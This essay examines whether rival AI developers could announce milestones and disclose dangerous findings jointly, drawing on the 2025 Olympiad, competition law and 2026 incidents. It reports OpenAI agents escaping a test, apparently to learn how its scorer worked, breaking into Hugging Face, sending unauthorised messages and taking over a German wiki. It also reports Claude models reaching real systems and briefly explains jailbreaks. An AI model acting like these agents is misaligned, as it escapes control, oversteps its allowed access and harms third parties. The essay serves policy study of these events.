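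Companies that control their own announcements can hide a failure. Before the 2025 Olympiad, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard worried in Jiang's discussion that nobody knew which companies would take part or which would stay silent if they did badly. Another mathematician, Patrick Massot, had heard that Google's AlphaProof team saw little point in competing, because gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like failure. He suspected this was a bluff. A joint announcement would be more credible if companies had to register before the test and let the judge publish the results, good or bad. ATLAS and CMS accepted a similar risk when CERN scheduled their seminar before either had a discovery.

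The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) has gone some way towards joint announcements. According to its *Rules & Format*, the 2026 track for AI models has written rules on evaluation, ranking and the publication of results. All the models appear on one leaderboard, so the companies' results are presented together but still ranked. IOAI's *AI Model Track* also shows how hard it is to keep a judge separate from the companies. Sponsors may enter two models free and other organisations one, with a fee of €25,000 for each extra model. Every company that registers may also nominate a member of the jury, subject to approval. These nominations give the jury useful expertise, but a stricter contest would keep contestants off the jury.

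### How much of the prize is credit?

Neither gold-medal model of 2025 was on sale, so neither company could earn revenue directly from the result that weekend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its model would not reach the public for "many months", while Google expected to give its version to trusted testers soon. The companies were competing for attention and for a reputation as the leader, which helps in recruiting researchers and winning over customers and investors. They could have shared most of the attention and prestige by announcing their results jointly.

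If a better reputation raised the valuation of a $1 trillion company by 1%, the company would be worth $10 billion more. A joint announcement could divide the part of that gain that depends on appearing to be first, but investors would still compare the companies' products, costs and sales. As in other races, the announcement would not divide revenue or possession of the capability.

The model of a race from structural biology gives a rough estimate of how much sharing credit matters. Suppose credit is a tenth of the prize, split 71/29, and the winner takes all the rest. The formula used earlier gives a working time of 0.67 years, and splitting the credit equally adds about a week. If the runner-up instead keeps 40% of the commercial prize, the working time rises by about nine months to 1.41 years, and equal credit adds nearly six weeks more. In this example, sharing the commercial prize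 adds far more time than sharing credit equally. The model was built for protein structures, so these figures are not forecasts for AI companies.

Nobody has measured that share for AI milestones. Customers can use several companies' models and switch between them, which suggests a company a few weeks behind loses little. A lead would be worth more if customers were slow to switch, or if the leading company could use its model to build the next one faster.

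### Would it slow anyone down?

The strongest reason for optimism is that a joint announcement lets a company claim a milestone without launching a product. A developer that fears losing the credit may release a model before it finishes testing. It could take longer over the release if an outside judge had certified the result and it knew that its rivals would say nothing before the agreed date. However, OpenAI and Google both claimed gold with models that they were not ready to release, so companies can already claim a milestone without a launch when it suits them. Companies that do launch early are more likely to be competing for customers than for credit.

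A contest with a fixed date also removes the benefit of finishing early. A system that could solve Olympiad problems in April has to wait until July for new ones, much as the Higgs teams had to wait for the accelerator. But developers still have good reason to work as hard as they can until July, and a contest with no fixed season wouldn't make them wait at all. An agreement the companies make after the test affects only the publicity.

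A common standard would be useful even if no developer slowed down. Developers would have to agree on the test harness, the number of attempts and the judge before they knew who was ahead, and customers and governments could then compare models properly. This benefit depends more on the shared test than on the shared date, which helps mainly because a company that has to announce alongside its rivals cannot as easily choose its own test conditions.

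Joint announcements might also give rivals practice in cooperating. Staff would learn whom to call at the other company and whether it keeps its word, which could help if the companies later had to coordinate something more serious, such as a joint safety report. But practice can go badly. At the 2025 Olympiad, companies that had agreed to wait watched another take the attention, which could easily have left them less willing to trust each other.

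A private deal between two American companies would not bind Huawei, Xiaohongshu or Moonshot, and any of them could publish first. Contest organisers are better placed than the companies to prevent this, because they can impose the same terms on all entrants, whatever their country. But those terms do not bind a company that doesn't enter, or an investor who downloads the problems and runs the models himself.

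Publicity could even make the race more intense. A milestone with a name, a date and a ceremony gives companies a target they might otherwise have ignored, and a larger audience gives them more reason to take part. The air-sampling biologists thought that publishing together had brought both their papers more attention. In AI development, extra attention could bring in money and new competitors. No study has compared the pace of AI development with and without joint announcements, so the size of this effect is unknown.

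### Agreements on timing and competition law

Competitors who agree on when to announce or launch something risk breaking competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development".

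An agreement to present test results on the same day probably carries little risk if each company can still sell its product whenever it likes. Customers may hear the results a few days later, but they can compare them fairly. An agreement to delay the product itself is much riskier, because customers get it later than they would if the companies competed.

Antitrust authorities have twice pursued carmakers over arrangements of the second kind. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American manufacturers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls while claiming to cooperate on a public problem. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission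 accepted some of the companies' technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank of cleaning fluid.

For AI developers, a shared test resembles the filler neck, and a promise not to release anything better than a rival's model resembles the agreement on exhaust. Saying that they delayed for safety might not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court would not accept an argument that competition itself was harmful. A narrower agreement, limited to finishing a particular safety test, would have a better chance in court, although no court has ruled on one between AI developers.

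The companies also have to be careful about what they tell each other. Expected launch dates and progress towards a milestone are commercially sensitive, and rivals who exchange them can coordinate without a written agreement. An independent judge could collect the results in confidence and set the announcement date, so that each company dealt only with the judge. But if the companies use the judge to pass messages or to enforce a delay in their products, the authorities may still treat the whole scheme as an agreement among them.

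The most effective changes in the worked example would therefore face the greatest legal difficulty. Companies can announce milestones together fairly safely, but to share a market or delay a product they would probably need a government's approval or a law requiring them to do so.

### Proposals to change the race itself

OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

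This would apply well before the work was finished. It would affect who has the system as well as who gets credit, since the second team would give up building a rival one, which makes it more like a merger than a tie. If every developer expected its competitors to keep such a promise, a team slightly behind would have less reason to cut corners to catch up.

It is hard to know when the promise applies. OpenAI would have to judge whether its rival was sufficiently safety-conscious, and it would have strong commercial reasons to decide that the rival was not. It would also need to know how close the rival was, which a secretive competitor hides. The charter did not say what OpenAI's investors or staff would get for helping, and combining two leading developers would invite scrutiny from competition authorities.

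Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked for conditions under which companies would cooperate without giving up the contest. They argue that competition can lead developers to invest less in safety than they would all prefer. Their analysis can be written as a simple choice. Let t be a company's confidence that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is worthwhile when

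t·J + (1 − t)·E > t·A + (1 − t)·R

The company gets J if both cooperate, E if it cooperates alone, A if it takes advantage of a cooperative rival, and R if neither cooperates. Raising t, J or E makes cooperation more likely, as does lowering A or R.

Suppose J is 5, A is 4, R is 2 and E is 1. A company should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If E rises to 1.75, a company loses less when its rival betrays it, and the threshold falls to 20%. But if A is 6, a company does better by betraying a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it, so it should not cooperate however much it trusts that rival. For a joint announcement, certification raises J because it gives the companies that wait something the others lack. Automatically releasing companies from the embargo as soon as anyone breaks it would raise E. Google seems to have got a similar release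 in 2025, but only two days after the embargo was broken.

Askell and colleagues recommend that companies correct mistaken beliefs about their rivals, work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to outside oversight and reward high safety standards. Companies can begin most of this long before anyone reaches a milestone, and much of it does not require them to agree on timing.

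In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk, who runs rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right".

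The pledges cover the part of the plan that each company can do alone. They do not include a limit on the pace of development, a common release date or a penalty for going faster, so the companies can still race each other. Embedded evaluators could make a later agreement more practical, because they would see each company's work before it was public and could certify a milestone or verify a pause. Agreeing on the pace would be harder. A few days after the essay, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

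## Could AI developers release dangerous findings together?

Rival AI developers can publish dangerous findings on a shared date, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But a shared date suits some findings much better than others. Discoverers competing for credit hurry to publish, but a developer whose model has broken into someone else's computers is reluctant to. It would probably prefer to announce the news late, or on a day when its rivals have similar news, so agreeing on a common date could delay disclosure further.

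### Three kinds of dangerous finding

A developer may find, before anyone has been harmed, that a model has a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through a serious cyberattack. If the model is unreleased, the developer still controls who can use it. After restricting access, the developer should first tell a government body that can test the model and judge the threat. Soon afterwards, it should privately tell other frontier developers, because their next models may have the same capability. If it tells no one, a rival could release an equally dangerous model without knowing what to test for. Before releasing the model, the developer should tell the public that the capability exists and what protects against it, but the public doesn't need the model's answers.

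If a model has already behaved dangerously, its developer should first tell the people whose systems or data the model reached, since they may need to change stolen passwords, and then tell authorities and other developers running similar tests. Prompt publication usually improves safety in these cases, because the developer can often close the gap in its own systems within days, and a general description of what went wrong is of little use to an attacker.

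A finding may be a method that would help others cause harm, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The finder should first tell whoever can repair the flaw, then publish after the repair, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Some flaws cannot be repaired. If a jailbreak works on a model that anyone can download, for example, the developer cannot recall the copies, and keeping the details private indefinitely may be the least bad choice. The finder can still announce that the safeguard fails, so that people stop relying on it.

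One event can produce all three findings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The event revealed what the agents could do, had a victim, and involved previously unknown software flaws. No single publication date suits all three findings, because the developer has to warn the victim at once and describe the event within days, but should hold back the details of each flaw until someone has fixed it.

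### Rivals testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. The companies relaxed some of the filters around their models that would have interfered with the tests, and exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. Each company used its own tests with few changes, rather than a shared set, so readers cannot combine the results into a ranking.

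Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, and refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. Each company published some results that favoured its rival, which makes both reports more believable than an ordinary comparison by a competitor.

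The shared date probably made this easier. If one report had come out a week before the other, one company would have faced a week of criticism before it could respond with its own results, and might have refused to take part again.

Waiting did little harm because customers were already using all the models. For the same reason, the exercise could not reveal a new capability before release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before publication. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, where a dangerous capability would normally appear first. Allowing such tests would have shown each company how far ahead or behind its rival was. Bowman and colleagues also had to leave out any test that required a model's private reasoning text. OpenAI thought that more standardised testing tools would make such exercises easier to repeat, and suggested that government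 institutes in the United States and Britain were well placed to help.

### Private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives developers a way to share findings that they do not want to publish. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 covering three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

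- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The Forum had already arranged for researchers at other firms to be told about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. The agreement specifies who is told about a finding privately, but it does not set a date for telling the public.

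A company that reports a dangerous capability also tells its rivals how advanced its model is, so it needs some assurance that they won't use the report to catch up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses of shared information, such as improving safeguards and designing safety tests. This offers only limited protection, because a rival that obeys the rule still knows that the capability is achievable.

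The six companies that piloted the sharing were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It also credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. These are the Forum's own judgements, and the update gives no figures. Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether members report their most serious findings or only those they lose little by sharing.

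### The Hugging Face reports of 26 August 2026

OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports on the Hugging Face incident on the same day. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts of its agents' activity. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important. They said it had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

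OpenAI drew on findings by Wijk and colleagues for its own report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI also describes that goal, but a merged report might have obscured the difference in emphasis.

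OpenAI asked the outside investigators to analyse only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That excluded the question of why OpenAI had not noticed sooner. By OpenAI's account, in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of events. The METR and Redwood team did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.

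Hugging Face was not part of the joint release. On 29 July it had published its own analysis, which Forlini found noticeably more technical than OpenAI's. Preparing the reports together delayed the details but not the warning, because by the time they came out, the public had known for five weeks that OpenAI was responsible.

### Separate disclosures of similar incidents

Other developers disclosed their own test incidents one at a time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after learning of OpenAI's incident. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems because a test environment that should have been sealed was open to the internet. Meta disclosed six days after Anthropic, and Google waited until September to report events from May.

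| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's earliest incident occurs, unnoticed |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees unauthorised messages and internet access |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
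| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and contacts the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes |
| 5 August | Meta publishes |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
| September | Google reports events from May |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had called in the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

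### What a common date would have changed

Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. If OpenAI had held the announcement for the joint release on 26 August, Anthropic might have kept testing for another 36 days in environments it wrongly believed were sealed. Its review found roughly one intrusion per 23,500 runs. At an assumed 1,000 runs a day, those 36 days would have produced about one and a half more intrusions on average. The true number could have been quite different, because four of the six runs with intrusions came from the same badly configured test.

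OpenAI could have prompted the same review by telling other developers privately on 21 July, but a private notice reaches only the companies on the list. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, from The Indian Express, names China's Moonshot AI alongside Anthropic and Meta as companies that reported incidents months after they happened. Moonshot was not one of the six companies in the Forum's pilot, so it probably would not have heard until OpenAI's public announcement.

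A shared reporting body might have helped earlier. If OpenAI had reported its late-May observations, the body could have advised every developer to check whether its test environments were really sealed. That advice would have come too late for Anthropic's April incident, but almost two months before Anthropic began its review. The body could also have collected the incidents in one format, making it easier to see that several companies had similar weaknesses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already has a common framework for reporting incidents. The European Commission (2025) said it wanted to align incident reporting with that framework in draft guidance on another part of the EU's AI law.

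A reporting body can circulate only incidents that someone has noticed. Anthropic did not know about its own incidents until late July, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected them either. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another case, discovered by outside researchers, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages. Better monitoring would have helped more in these cases than any agreement about publication dates.

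A common date could still be useful for disclosing old incidents that no longer threaten anyone. A company would be less embarrassed if its rivals disclosed theirs on the same day, so a shared date might bring out cases that would otherwise stay hidden. The companies would have to warn the victims beforehand, and new incidents should not wait for the next shared date.

### Coordinated pausing

An agreement about disclosure does not stop anyone from building a more dangerous model in the meantime. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett addressed this problem in a 2023 paper on "coordinated pausing". In their scheme, a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and pauses certain research and development when a model fails. Other developers receive notice and pause related work too. They all resume only after the capability has been analysed and adequate safeguards are in place.

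Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed its tests. In the fourth, the law would require them to test and pause.

The scheme goes further than a joint announcement because it reduces the penalty for finding a problem. A developer that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, which gives it a reason not to look too hard for problems. If they all pause, it loses time but keeps its position. Companies that have found nothing also lose time, however, and they may suspect that the discoverer is exaggerating to hold them back. An outside auditor would ease that suspicion. A private pausing agreement could also break competition law, so the version required by law carries less legal risk.

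Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work in the summer of 2026, but they did not coordinate the pauses in this way. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, after it saw signs of trouble in its own transcripts. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs after the Hugging Face incident. Each company was responding to problems in its own systems, and OpenAI's incident did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

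### If two developers found the same capability

Imagine that a developer called Alder finds that its unreleased model can break into the control systems of power stations. Nine days later, a rival called Birch makes the same discovery about its own model. Neither knows about the other. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Private notice.** Each company restricts access to its model and files a dated, sealed report with an outside verifier, perhaps a government testing institute. The report describes the capability and the test but leaves out working attacks.
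2. **Outside verification.** The verifier tests both models under the same conditions. It tells each company that somebody else has made a matching report, but not how good the other model is.
3. **Notice to government.** Both companies inform the responsible agencies within any legal deadline, without waiting for the verifier to finish.
4. **Time for safeguards.** The verifier sets a limit of 60 days from Alder's report. It privately warns the makers of the control systems and tells other frontier developers what to test for. Alder and Birch build safeguards, and the verifier tries to defeat them.
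5. **Joint statement.** By day 60, the companies publish what the models can do in general terms, what the verifier found, which safeguards exist and when each report arrived.
6. **Rule for a leak.** If the news gets out early, the verifier releases a short statement that it prepared in the first week, and both companies are free to comment. Anyone in immediate danger gets a full warning at once, whatever the embargo says.

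The dated reports preserve Alder's nine-day lead, and the verifier acts as the broker. Without a broker, the two companies might never learn that they had the same problem. The procedure would also work if Birch had found nothing, except that Alder would make the final statement alone. The companies do not promise each other to withhold their models from sale, but a regulator could require that, or each company could decide separately to do it.

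Whether 60 days is too long depends on what happens to people who have not heard the news. Let m be the extra chance of serious misuse if the companies publish before the safeguards are ready. Let u be the chance, for each day of silence, of equally serious harm that a warning would have prevented, and c the share of that daily risk that private warnings remove. Waiting is worthwhile only if the safeguards will be ready within

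T = m / [u · (1 − c)]

days. Suppose m is 2% and u is 0.05%. Without private warnings, the longest worthwhile wait is 40 days, so the 60-day limit is too generous. If private warnings remove three-quarters of the daily risk, the limit rises to 160 days. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI capability, but the formula suggests that the companies should settle the list of people to warn before they argue over the length of the embargo.

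### When waiting becomes concealment

An agreement to wait could give both companies an excuse never to publish. Developers have stayed silent even without such an agreement. OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

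Developers can also delay findings without deciding to hide them. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models, the oldest about an event in October 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that the company admitted it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. A joint statement with a rival could encourage the same habit, because the developers will often have one more result to add.

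Under its new disclosure rules, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have been one of them. Such cases take longer to investigate, but a company also has the most reason to delay them.

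The hypothetical procedure guards against this by giving the verifier control of the date. Alder and Birch could ask for more time, but the verifier would have to publish any decision to extend the limit. It could also publish how many sealed reports it held and the age of the oldest, which would expose a growing backlog without revealing the reports' contents. These protections depend on the verifier's independence, because a body that relied on the developers for its income would find it harder to refuse them. This is one reason METR's policy of taking no payment matters.

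### When a warning advertises the capability

A joint statement would reveal to governments, criminals and other developers that a dangerous capability exists. Two companies reporting the same thing are also more convincing than one, which helps both defenders and anyone deciding whether to spend money on copying the capability. Leaving out the methods only partly solves the problem, because knowing that something is possible saves a competitor from wasting effort on a dead end.

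Two companies made the discovery nine days apart, so a third is probably not far behind, which weakens this objection. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly predicted that many other models, including freely available ones, would soon have comparable abilities. The objection is stronger when one company is far ahead. That company could reasonably tell the government and the affected industries, and delay the public statement for as long as its lead seemed likely to last, though companies sometimes misjudge their lead.

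### When the law forbids delay

Some rules require developers to report incidents sooner than a 60-day embargo would allow. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Next Web reports that the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In California, developers have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings.

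These laws require companies to report to the authorities, though, and an embargo only has to keep findings from the public. California cannot release the contents of the reports in response to public records requests, although it may share them with legislators and the governor, and from 2027 it will produce a report on the incidents it receives (CalMatters, 2025). Alder and Birch could therefore meet a 24-hour deadline and still publish together two months later.

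A larger difficulty is that the laws may not apply to the finding at all. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises the state's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes catastrophic harm that has already happened and the unauthorised transfer of a model. A capability that Alder discovers in its own tests fits neither category. California also requires large developers to submit periodic summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a summary could arrive long after the discovery. The Next Web points out that in Europe the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never released. There is also no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that does no measurable harm.

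Lawmakers could close these gaps with broader duties, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies might tell rivals less about near-misses if doing so created a duty to report them to a regulator. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but the concern is reasonable. A law could reduce this risk by treating a sealed report to an approved verifier as a report to the government, so that sharing a finding would create no extra duty. The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then. A regulator could ask for a few lines within a day or two on what happened and who might be affected, and for an explanation later.
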